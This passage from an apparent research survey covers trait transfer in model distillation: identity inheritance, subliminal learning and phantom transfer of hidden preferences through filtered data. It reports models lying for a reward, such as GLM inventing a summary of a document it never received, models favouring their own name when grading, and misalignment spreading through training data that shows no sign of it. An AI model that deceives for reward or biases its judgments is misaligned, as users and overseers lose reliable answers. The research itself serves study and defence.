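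Six teachers answered the remaining prompts: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Zhong then used a text filter to drop every example whose prompt or answer mentioned a model, a lab or AI in general. The filter removed only about 1.2% of the examples. Zhong kept 1,000 per teacher and used answers that people had written to the same kind of prompts as a control.

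Zhong fine-tuned several students on each dataset with LoRA for one pass through the data, which took only 16 updates at 64 examples per update. Each student then answered 22 questions about its identity, eight times each, without a system prompt. GPT-4.1-mini recorded which model the student claimed to be. The clearest results came from the base model OLMo-3-32B.

| Teacher | Name counted | Before fine-tuning | After human answers | After the teacher's answers |
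|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT | 25.6% | 45.5% | 70.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude | 4.0% | 2.8% | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude | 4.0% | 2.8% | 54.0% |

Fine-tuning OLMo on answers written entirely by people raised its claims to be GPT by 20 percentage points. This happened partly because OLMo named a model more often, in 62.5% of its answers, up from 50.0%, and partly because GPT's share of those named answers rose from 51% to 73%. So learning to answer requests like an assistant was enough to make OLMo use its default name, that of the most famous assistant, more often.

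OLMo's claims to be Claude can't be explained by a default, because the rate was only 2.8% after training on human answers. OLMo also couldn't have copied the name from Claude's answers, because the filter had removed it. The remaining explanation is that something else in those answers made the name "Claude" more likely. Answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect of this kind.

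The pre-training data may explain why teachers differ. OLMo-3's corpus is public, and Zhong found 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT in it but only 65,831 of DeepSeek, a ratio of about 950 to 1. OLMo therefore had much less text from which to learn how DeepSeek writes. Counts for Claude and Gemini are less reliable because some hits may concern paintings or astronomy. An earlier OLMo corpus contains a pasted conversation in which Claude, under its own name, makes the case for Anthropic's assistant in several polished sentences. A model could learn to connect a style with a name from text like this.

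Zhong tested nine base models and found a stronger effect in those whose training data ended later. After training on GPT-4o's answers, every base model except the old Pythia claimed to be GPT significantly more often. Training on Claude's answers increased claims to be Claude only in OLMo-3 and later models, and training on Gemini's answers increased claims to be Gemini only in Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. This is what one would expect if a student can recall only names and styles that were common in its pre-training data.

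The students also tended to name the wrong version. After training on Sonnet 4's answers, the largest Qwen 3.5 model introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. Those answers didn't contain that name, so Qwen must have learned it earlier. Zhong found the same preference for older, better-known versions across the students. This preference may also explain why GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 generally passed on their names less well than GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, since newer models write less like the ChatGPT and Claude text that dominates the students' pre-training data. OLMo-3-32B is an exception because the two versions of Claude affected it about equally.

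Students that had already been post-trained gave more uneven results. Of ten such models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the largest Qwen 3.5 changed most. Nvidia's Nemotron models barely changed, and GPT-OSS only claimed more often to be GPT. The base versions of Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B changed much more than their assistant versions. Training a model on its own name probably protects it from taking its teacher's, which makes the test hard to use for detecting distillation.

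Zhong ran each condition only once and did not tune the learning rate. Each student gave 176 answers, eight to each of 22 questions. If all the answers were independent, a figure near 50% would have a standard error of about 4 points. But answers to the same question tend to agree, and if each question counts only once, the standard error is nearly 11 points. The 50-point rise in claims to be Claude is far too large to be noise in either case. OLMo's 25-point rise after training on GPT-4o's answers is less certain by itself, although similar rises in the other base models support it.

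### Whether the student responds to style

To find out which features of the answers led students to take Sonnet 4's name, Zhong had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the answers in the style of a caveman. A formatted list of territories, for example, became sentences like "Brazil have Rio de Janeiro." The rewriting kept most of the content but removed the headings, bullet points and ordinary grammar. Zhong then repeated the fine-tuning on the three post-trained students that had responded most to Sonnet 4.

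After GPT-4.1-mini rewrote Claude's answers in a different style, the rise in claims to be Claude nearly disappeared in two of the three models. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept 28 points of its 66-point rise. Zhong concluded that style was the main factor, and that DeepSeek also responded to the answers' content. However, every word now came from GPT-4.1-mini, so the rewriting could also have removed subtler traces of Claude in the wording.

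A follow-up, *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* (2026), separates the effect of which model wrote the training data from the effect of the style it was written in. Its researchers had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer requests while imitating one another. The prompt either named the model to imitate or gave three unlabelled examples of that model's answers. Three students, six pairings of writer and imitated model, and two prompting methods made 36 fine-tuning runs, which otherwise followed Zhong's procedure.

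The researchers first repeated the basic experiment without imitation. Students claimed their teacher's name 17.1 points more often after training on its answers than after training on human answers, and the results for individual pairs had a correlation of 0.825 with Zhong's. But the Qwen student claimed to be GPT less often, by 25 points, after training on GPT-4o's answers, and the researchers could not explain why.

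The researchers also found a problem with the human control. Fine-tuning on human answers sharply reduced how often DeepSeek and GPT-OSS gave their own names, while fine-tuning on AI answers reduced it less. GPT-OSS shares a name with its teacher GPT-4o, so some of its apparent gain may come from keeping its own name rather than learning its teacher's. They therefore compared each imitation run with a run on the same writer's ordinary answers.

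When a teacher imitated another model, its students picked up some of that model's style, but there was no clear effect on how often they claimed to be that model. A classifier trained to tell the three teachers' ordinary answers apart was right 82.1% of the time. By its measure, imitation made the teachers' answers 13.7 points more like the imitated model's, and made the students' later answers to neutral prompts 10.6 points more like the imitated model's. Students' claims to be the imitated model rose by 0.28 points (95% confidence interval −1.62 to +2.18). They still claimed the real writer's name far more often than students trained on human answers did.

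This counts against the idea that style alone recalls the name, but doesn't refute it, because the imitations were incomplete. In 35 of the 36 runs, the classifier still found the student's writing most similar to the real writer's. If a student names whichever model its training text resembles most, a partial imitation would leave the name unchanged. The strongest imitation, in which Gemini copied GPT from examples, is a better test. Over three training runs per student, it moved the students' writing 30.5 points towards GPT's, while their claims to be GPT fell by 2.5 points, which could easily be chance. So the features the classifier relies on are probably not quite the ones that recall a name.

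DeepSeek was again a partial exception. When the prompt told Gemini to imitate Claude by name, DeepSeek's identity claims shifted from Gemini towards Claude by 28.4 points, compared with its claims after Gemini's ordinary answers. When Gemini worked from unlabelled examples instead, the shift was 15.9 points, even though DeepSeek's writing moved further towards Claude's. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek may respond more to how Claude handles requests, which Gemini can imitate when told to, than to how Claude phrases its answers.

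### The persona selection model

If text without names can make a student call itself Claude, it might also make the student behave like Claude in other ways. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three Anthropic researchers, offers a theory of why this could happen. It proposes that a model learns in pre-training to simulate many personas, or characters, from the people, fictional figures and AI systems in its data. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. The researchers credit the idea to several earlier writers and say that they named it and gathered the evidence.

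The theory predicts what a model will learn from a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer. In its strictest form, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating, in which each example makes the personas likely to have written it more probable. For two candidates, Claude and ChatGPT, this gives:

new odds of Claude = old odds × product over all answers of P(answer | Claude) / P(answer | ChatGPT)

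Small differences add up quickly. Before fine-tuning, OLMo-3-32B claimed to be GPT about six times as often as Claude. Suppose that, on average, Claude is 1% more likely than GPT to write each training answer. Over 1,000 answers, the odds of Claude over GPT grow about 21,000-fold, from 6 to 1 against to more than 3,000 to 1 in favour. If the student can't tell the two models' prose apart, the odds don't change. Unchanged odds would fit Pythia, whose training data contains little or no text by either model.

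The actual student claimed to be Claude only about half the time. Sixteen updates to a small set of added weights evidently moved it in the predicted direction, but not nearly as far as a full Bayesian update would have. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong. They also cite work in which small models fine-tuned on chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities, which selecting an existing persona can't explain.

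The best evidence for the theory comes from cases where narrow training changes a model broadly. Researchers who fine-tuned models to write insecure code found that the models also began to express a wish to harm people. The training did not have this effect when the training prompts asked for insecure code. The theory explains both results, because a character who secretly adds security holes is probably malicious, while one who adds them on request is only following instructions. In GPT-4o, researchers identified a pattern of internal activity that strongly controlled this broad misbehaviour and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents.

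Marks and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. They gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model answered in German when they told it to respond as Pangolin. A model can therefore learn to attach a behaviour to a name from descriptions alone. Web text contains many descriptions of how Claude and ChatGPT behave, so a student could acquire a rough version of either character without any distillation.

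### Telling seven models that they are Claude

In a study published on July 24, 2026, Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim tested whether telling a model that it is Claude makes it behave more like Claude, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. They reasoned that it should if the model had learned Claude as a separate character. If the model had learned only the name, or if Claude's text had blended into its ordinary persona, its behaviour should stay the same.

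Researchers tested three Chinese models (Kimi K3, Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.2) and four Western ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B). They changed only the line of the system prompt that assigned each model an identity. They then measured whether the model accepted the name, how openly it answered questions on six subjects that China censors, and how often it lied when a prompt offered a reward for lying.

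Kimi K3 was the only model that claimed a false identity without any prompt. On July 17 it called itself Kimi in six of ten runs and Claude in the other four. Berczi and Kim repeated the test through the same service on July 20, and it answered Kimi all ten times. If it had still been calling itself Claude 40% of the time, the probability of ten Kimi answers in a row would have been about 0.6%. Berczi and Kim suspect that Moonshot had changed something on its servers. Ryan Greenblatt, who probed the same model at about the same time, also found that it claimed to be Claude, though mostly in answer to one phrasing.

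Most models readily accepted a new name. In 29 of 38 combinations of model and assigned identity, the model used the assigned name in at least nine of ten runs, and some also changed their stated knowledge cutoff. Kimi accepted new names least often. It used "Claude" in five of ten runs and, according to TechFeed, "ChatGPT" in three and "DeepSeek" in two. Berczi and Kim warn that developers often train their models to reject the name ChatGPT, because open models have so often claimed it by mistake. A model may therefore accept "Claude" more readily than "ChatGPT" only because it wasn't trained to reject "Claude".

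#### Political questions

GLM's answers to political questions changed the most. It gave uncensored answers to 17% of them without a system prompt and to 85% when told that it was Claude. But the developer's country seems to matter more than the name Claude. When prompts said that a Western lab had developed GLM, 62 to 81% of its answers were uncensored, compared with 27% for a lab in Beijing. GLM appears to have learned that assistants from different countries answer these questions differently, and to answer accordingly.

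The other models did not respond in this way. Qwen gave no uncensored answers under any name and instead repeated the Chinese government's position. The four Western models gave uncensored answers more than 95% of the time, even when told they were GLM or DeepSeek. The test could show little about Kimi, because Moonshot's API blocked 40 of the 48 questions before they reached the model. The only questions that got through were about Xinjiang, and Kimi answered them with the government's position whether or not the prompt called it Claude.

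#### Lying for a reward

GLM also lied less when told that it was Claude, but a control experiment showed that the name had little to do with it. In one scenario, a hiring manager asks whether the model has finished summarising a 50-page document that it never received, and says that only candidates who answer yes will get the job. Without a system prompt, GLM invented a summary. When told that it was Claude, it refused to lie. Across all five scenarios, its rate of deceptive answers fell from 63–69% to 22%.

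Berczi and Kim then replaced Claude with other identities, including ChatGPT, GLM's own name and an unnamed "helpful assistant". The rate fell to 20–40% with each of them, and Claude had no statistically clear advantage. Even a system prompt that contained only the date reduced it to 43%. So most of the improvement came from having any system prompt, and much of the rest came from the suggestion that the model was an assistant.

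Telling a model that it was Claude did not always make it more honest. Llama's lying rate rose from 74% to 87%, and Gemma's from 87% to 97%, possibly because the prompt encouraged them to treat the scenario as a game. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Kimi almost never lied, with or without the prompt. Kimi's rate was 1% in both cases, so the name could hardly have lowered it.

#### Claude's turns of phrase

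Style gave clearer evidence that GLM associates the name with a particular character. Berczi and Kim chose several expressions by hand and measured what share of each model's answers to the deception scenarios contained them.

| Model | A preface such as "I want to be direct with you" | "genuinely" | "I appreciate" | Em dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 92% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 37% | 0% | 92% |
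| GLM, no prompt | 12% | 28% | 11% | 54% |
| GLM as Claude | 42% | 69% | 61% | 93% |
| Kimi, no prompt | 11% | 56% | 21% | 95% |
| Kimi as Claude | 11% | 48% | 23% | 92% |

When GLM answered as Claude, it used the first two expressions much more often, as the real Claude does. But it also began to write "I appreciate" in most of its answers and em dashes in nearly all of them, while Sonnet 4.6 almost never used either here. GLM seems to have learned a caricature of Claude, or perhaps the habits of older Claude models. A student that takes a teacher's name may therefore copy what its training data associates with that name rather than what the current teacher does.

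Kimi's style hardly changed. Berczi and Kim conclude that it has no separate Claude character, and that any Claude text in its training data merged into its ordinary persona. The evidence is thinner than for GLM because Kimi accepted the name Claude only half the time, its API blocked most of the political questions, and it already answered the deception scenarios honestly. The main evidence is therefore the counts of favourite expressions. These don't suggest that Kimi's ordinary persona is Claude under another name either, since Kimi used Claude's honesty preface about an eighth as often as Sonnet 4.6 did, and em dashes about as often as GPT-5.2.

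### When behaviour follows the name

A name is most likely to change a behaviour that the model has already learned to vary with context. GLM could answer questions about Tiananmen Square openly, and the prompt affected whether it did. Qwen's answers didn't depend on the identity it was given. Gemma's unusual reaction to having its work repeatedly rejected was also fixed. It expressed growing distress and "self-terminated" in nine runs out of nine, even when told that it was Claude. No other model did this when told that it was Gemma.

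Some of a model's behaviour follows whatever name it is given, even a false one. Lehr and colleagues had models match their own names and rivals' names to good and bad words. Through the API, without being told its identity, GPT-4o showed no preference between GPT and Gemini. It favoured GPT in 94% of its choices when told that it was ChatGPT, and in 0.2% when told that it was Gemini. The prompt "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the preference for GPT, so mentioning the name was not enough.

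The effect appeared even with Kingo, a model the researchers had invented. No training data could have described Kingo's character, so the models must have a general tendency to favour whatever name they have. A student that wrongly identifies itself as Claude could therefore rate Claude more favourably, for example when grading other models' answers, without having inherited any preference from Claude.

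Most of these results come from system prompts, and a name that a student learns in training might bring more behaviour with it. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues found that on GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, which take on personas readily, a two-sentence prompt produced a persona at least as deep as fine-tuning did. A commenter was sceptical, citing other work in which prompting and fine-tuning differed greatly when users tried to push the model out of character.

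In Zhong's experiment, the largest Qwen 3.5 model claimed to be Claude in 40.3% of its answers about its identity after fine-tuning on Sonnet 4's everyday answers, compared with 4.0% after fine-tuning on human answers. Zhong then asked the student trained on Sonnet 4's answers 20 sensitive questions about China, five times each. Sonnet 4 almost never asserted the Chinese government's position, but the student still did so significantly more often. In all five answers about Taiwan, the student called the island an inalienable part of China, while Sonnet 4 hedged every time.

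A likely reason this student did not pick up Claude's political answers is that its training data contained only everyday requests, with many examples of how Claude writes and few, if any, of how Claude discusses Taiwan. Similarly, CTGT's financial data did not change GPT-OSS-120B's political answers. A less likely explanation is that many of the student's political answers came from its usual persona, since it claimed to be Claude less than half the time. That may have happened, but Berczi and Kim's Qwen, a different version, gave no uncensored answers even with a prompt stating that it was Claude.

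Asking a student about its character can't replace tests like these. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) had twelve models predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer under pressure, and compared the predictions with the models' actual behaviour. The average correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. A model's description of itself seems to reflect a general idea of how AI assistants behave, and tends to be flattering.

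A model that answers personality questionnaires like Claude has not necessarily inherited Claude's behaviour. In Berczi and Kim's tests, Kimi's answers were statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet 4.6's on seven of eight traits. GLM's answers matched Sonnet's almost as well, yet without a system prompt GLM lied in about two-thirds of the scenarios in which Sonnet almost never lied.

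## Traits passed on through data that shows no sign of them

Zhong's students learned to call themselves Claude from text that never named Claude, but that text was still recognisably Claude's. A student can also acquire a trait from data with no visible connection to it, such as lists of numbers. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

### The number experiment

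Cloud's team told a teacher model in its system prompt that it loved a particular animal, such as the owl, and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. When asked in many phrasings to name its favourite animal, this student model often named the teacher's.

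The effect can be strong. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 25,800 number lists from a teacher told to love cats. With the settings that worked best, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time. Many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but still mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to everyday requests.

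Subliminal learning is also inconsistent. According to Nief, Fu and colleagues in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud's team found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. It usually requires tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

Other traits can pass in the same way. Cloud's team reported that a student trained on a misaligned teacher's reasoning traces became misaligned too, behaving in harmful ways its developer did not intend. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* describes teachers that favoured one answer letter in multiple-choice questions. The bias passed to the student in seven of eight models, but the shift ranged from under 0.2 percentage points to about 10. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh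 and colleagues (2026) connected a student to an image generator, which then drew the student's favoured animal more often.

To check whether the filter had missed some hint about owls, Cloud's team had other models inspect the data, and also placed examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them. Neither method revealed the trait. The team also shuffled the numbers across all the answers, which kept every number but destroyed the order. This sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so the trait did not depend only on how often the teacher wrote each number. In the most informative control, which used a different student model, Qwen trained on data from GPT-4o and the effect fell almost to zero.

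### Why imitation pulls the student towards the teacher

Cloud's team proved a theorem that helps explain why the teacher and student should start as the same model. It assumes that both begin with the same parameters, that the teacher takes one small training step to acquire the trait, and that the student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs. The student can imitate the teacher on any inputs.

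The argument is short if the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let Δ_T be the teacher's change in parameters, and let J be the matrix that records how much each output on the chosen inputs changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then shift by about JΔ_T. One step of size η towards them gives the student's change, Δ_S:

Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

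The student therefore never moves against the teacher's direction. The teacher's step reduced its loss on the trait, so the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged.

A toy model with two parameters, u and v, both starting at 0, illustrates this. The model's cat score, which measures how readily it names cats, is u + v. Its number score, which measures how readily it writes 7 rather than 4, is 3u − v. One step of training to favour cats moves the teacher to u = v = 0.1. This raises its cat score and, as a side effect, its number score to 0.2.

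The student also starts at 0 and trains only to match the teacher's number score. Gradient descent raises u three times as much as it lowers v, and reaches the target at u = 0.06 and v = −0.02. The student's cat score is then 0.04, a fifth of the teacher's, although nothing in its training concerned cats.

A different model may have a number score of u − 3v. If it trains on the same teacher's data, its number score reaches 0.2 at u = 0.02 and v = −0.06, and its cat score falls to −0.04. But if the teacher had also started as this model, learning to favour cats would have moved the teacher's number score to −0.2, and copying that would have raised the student's cat score to 0.04. Training on the numbers reliably passes on the preference for cats only if the student's parameters link the two scores in the same way as the teacher's.

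The theorem doesn't predict the size of the effect or rule out the transfer of traits between different models. It also doesn't strictly cover the main experiment, in which a system prompt gave the teacher its preference without changing any parameters. However, Cloud's team also found the effect with teachers fine-tuned to have the preference.

Real training takes many steps, and the student's parameters soon move away from the shared starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the pull persists in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started with the same weights but trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise.

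Over 100 runs, the student recognised 55% of real digits on average, where guessing would give 10%. Its training steps were almost at right angles to the direction that would have improved digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the small component along that direction added up. When the researchers removed this component, accuracy fell to 10% while the student still matched the spare outputs equally well, so the component had caused the transfer.

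### What carries the preference

In 2025 Zur and colleagues proposed that some number tokens are entangled with animal names. A language model calculates every token's score from one internal vector, which has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so it can't raise each score independently. Making "owl" more likely might also make "087" more likely, and a student model trained on "087" would then output "owl" more often.

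*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt that entanglement explains how the preference passes to the student. First, Schrodi and colleagues had shown that it still passes when students train only on tokens that aren't entangled with the animal. Second, entanglement should make the animal's name more likely in any answer, but a student that favours cats never answers "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal.

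Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. At most positions in a list, a teacher told to love owls and one told to love cats would choose the same digit, which gives the student no information about the animal. Students trained only on the divergence tokens still picked up the preference, and excluding those tokens weakened the transfer.

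Later measurements support this account. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compares the probability of each token under biased and neutral prompts. On average, five tokens accounted for about 67% of the total difference in sequences from a teacher that favoured owls, and about 71% in sequences from a teacher prompted to give malicious responses. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that training on the most influential tokens that were not divergence tokens failed to reproduce the effect. However, divergence tokens worked less well on OLMo, and knowing where they occur doesn't explain how learning a digit changes an answer about animals.

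Blank and colleagues offer an explanation based on their finding that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The student can reproduce the teacher's digits by learning a similar vector, which also changes its answers about animals. Removing the vector while the teacher wrote its lists eliminated nearly all the transfer. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student more than halved its preference. Preferences did not transfer for four animals whose vectors could not shift the model's preference at all.

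Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found only part of this pattern. Their student models learned a steering vector when the teacher had been steered with one, but not when the teacher had a system prompt. Hadley and Gultepe used different models from Blank's team. They also compared each student with a vector taken from requests such as "Tell me about" an animal, whereas Blank's team used the shift that the teacher's own system prompt caused.

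Hadley and Gultepe also tested whether the numbers carry some faint meaning, such as extra nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. If meaningful associations carried the preference, the noise should have weakened the effect. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama, which suggests that accidental connections inside the model carry much of the signal.

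The form of the signal seems to differ between models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced each number in the training lists with a random one, drawn according to how often the teacher began a list with it. This kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models with 160 million parameters, but 5 to 36% in OLMo models with a billion parameters. The Pythia result contrasts with the earlier shuffling test on GPT-4.1 nano, where frequencies alone carried little of the signal.

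### Whether LoRA causes the effect

The rank of a LoRA update sets how many independent directions it can use to change each weight matrix. Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 number lists at a range of ranks. Transfer peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and was weak at the lowest and highest ranks. Transfer disappeared under full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Blank's team also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models.

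Feng and colleagues showed that this conclusion depended on the training settings. Nief's team had trained every rank with the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, but low ranks need a higher rate. When Feng's team tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256.

The amount of data mattered too. With 25,800 lists, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat only 3% of the time, but with 500,000 it acquired a strong preference for it. Repeating a set of 10,000 lists 40 times did not have the same effect at higher ranks. Tang's team independently found transfer under full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model.

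The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA, though LoRA makes it much easier to produce. Feng and colleagues think this is because a restricted update makes the lists hard to memorise, so training favours a simpler change that also happens to express the preference. Penalties that kept the LoRA updates small also strengthened transfer. Their headline figures come from the learning rate that gave the most transfer at each rank, so they show how much transfer is possible rather than how much to expect from a typical training run.

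Nief's other main finding still holds, that the preference often appeared only when the test used the same system prompt as the training. One student was trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". It named wolves in 50.4% of answers under that prompt but in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Switching on the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect in students taught to prefer cats or eagles. Feng's team used the default prompt in both training and testing, so their results don't contradict Nief's finding. A developer who tests a student under a different prompt from the one used in training could miss a preference that its users would see.

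### When the student starts from a different model

Cloud's team could not transfer traits from GPT-4o to Qwen, which suggested that the teacher and student must share a starting point. Tang's team tested this with families of small models that differ in one respect at a time. They counted the students that became more likely to name the teacher's animal than any student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers.

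| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these results were statistically significant, so traits can pass between models without a shared starting point, although sharing one makes a large difference. The medians leave out the many students that showed no clear effect, and some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after such long training that the students became worse at modelling ordinary language.

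Traits passed between different models more consistently when the student learned from the teacher's full token probabilities instead of its text, with transfer in 26 of 30 pairings. These probabilities can reveal a preference directly, because a teacher that favours bears gives "bear" a higher probability even where it writes another word. When Tang's team removed animal names from the loss in one version of this test, almost none of the preference passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

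*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar distinction. When students learned through randomly chosen extra outputs, the student that shared the teacher's starting point acquired more of the trait in all sixteen trials. When the signal ran through the vocabulary, which different models share, students with either starting point acquired the trait.

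### Phantom transfer

Ordinary prose can carry a hidden preference from one model family to another much more strongly than numbers can. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it give short answers to the Alpaca prompts. They removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns for the target. They then deleted any answer that a second model, which was given the target, flagged for remaining positive sentiment.

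The surviving answers looked like ordinary brief replies, such as one that defined an API as a software intermediary, but students trained on them still acquired the preference. The table shows how often students named the target as their favourite after training on answers from Gemma-3-12B.

| Student | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78% | 66% |
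| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |
| Gemma-4-12B-it | 6% | 38% |

Students trained on answers the same teacher gave without the hidden preference scored at or near zero. The GPT students trained on larger datasets than the others, so the rows aren't a fair ranking of the models' susceptibility.

The mechanism probably differs from that of the number experiment. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations between wording and subjects in pre-training because they read similar text. A slightly British phrase can then suggest the United Kingdom to a student from any model family. Some answers that passed the first filters contained such traces, including "bin liners" in a list of things people forget when planning a party. Open-ended prompts, which leave the teacher more choice of words, also transferred the preference better. With 5,000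 open-ended prompts, students named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for moderately open-ended prompts.

These traces are easier to find across a whole dataset than in a single answer. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the list for an unbiased answer to the same prompt, and averaged the differences. They then looked for the words whose own lists were closest to this average. For GPT-4.1's dataset about the United Kingdom, these included "telly", "bloke" and "chap".

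The method usually identified the right subject when the unbiased answers came from the same teacher, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With unbiased answers from other models, the score fell to 0.46. So the phantom transfer data does contain signs of the trait, but they are spread too thinly for a reader to notice by checking one answer at a time.

### Ordinary synthetic data

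Most of the distillation between companies described earlier involves a teacher and student with different base models, so number lists or similarly neutral data are unlikely to pass on much. Phantom transfer is the more relevant risk, because it doesn't depend on shared weights and most synthetic data is prose. The names that students recalled from Claude's style also passed between different base models, so that effect resembles phantom transfer more than the number experiment.

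The risk from shared weights is greater within a company. A developer may fine-tune one copy of a base model, use it to write training data and then train another copy on that data. CTGT did something similar when it trained GPT-OSS-120B on corrected versions of the model's own answers. An unwanted trait in the first copy could then reach the second, even through text unrelated to the trait. The risk is lower when a large model is distilled into a smaller one, because models of different sizes can't have the same initial weights. Tang's team found transfer between two sizes of Pythia, but it was usually weak.

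The experiments also use unusually concentrated data. Each teacher model has one strong preference, which it is often instructed to express, and it usually writes every training example. An ordinary teacher's preferences are milder, and developers mix its text with other sources. In Draganov's tests, 2,000 biased answers among 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000. The share of biased text therefore mattered more than the amount, so adding clean data should weaken the effect.

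A model can also pass on a preference without writing any of the training data. In a method called logit-linear selection, a model with a hidden preference scores existing pairs of better and worse answers. The developer keeps the pairs in which the preference makes the better answer look especially likely, and a student trained on them can acquire the preference. Developers who use one model to choose another's training examples could therefore pass on the first model's traits, even if people wrote all the examples.

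Developers can't tell from the data alone how much of a trait will pass to the student model. In Feng's experiments, the same number lists had almost no effect with one training method and produced a strong preference with another. A developer who reuses a dataset with a new method would need to repeat the tests on the resulting model.

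## Why models from different developers write and err alike

Models from competing companies often resemble each other even when neither is known to have been trained on the other's output. For example, most will compare time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it. Models can share wording, ideas or mistakes, and each kind of similarity needs its own measure.

| What two models share | How researchers measure it |
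|---|---|
| Wording | overlap in the word sequences of their answers |
| Ideas | similarity of the answers' embeddings, or how often both choose the same answer from many valid ones |
| Mistakes | how often both give the same wrong answer, compared with chance |

Researchers usually compare embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent texts) by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. Classifiers can still tell models apart by style, because two answers that make the same point can differ in their openings and formatting.

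### Similar ideas in different words

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations. Its main results cover 25 models, each of which answered every query 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o it was 0.81, and both models used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a range of phone cases. On average, the 50 most similar answers to a query came from about eight different models.

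These scores overstate how similar the ideas are, because any two answers to one question share its topic and much of its vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in Jiang's study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and vocabulary don't explain all of the similarity. The time metaphor is also an extreme example. In Schaeffer's test, 80.5% of answers compared time to a river, but metaphors for most of the other eleven topics varied more.

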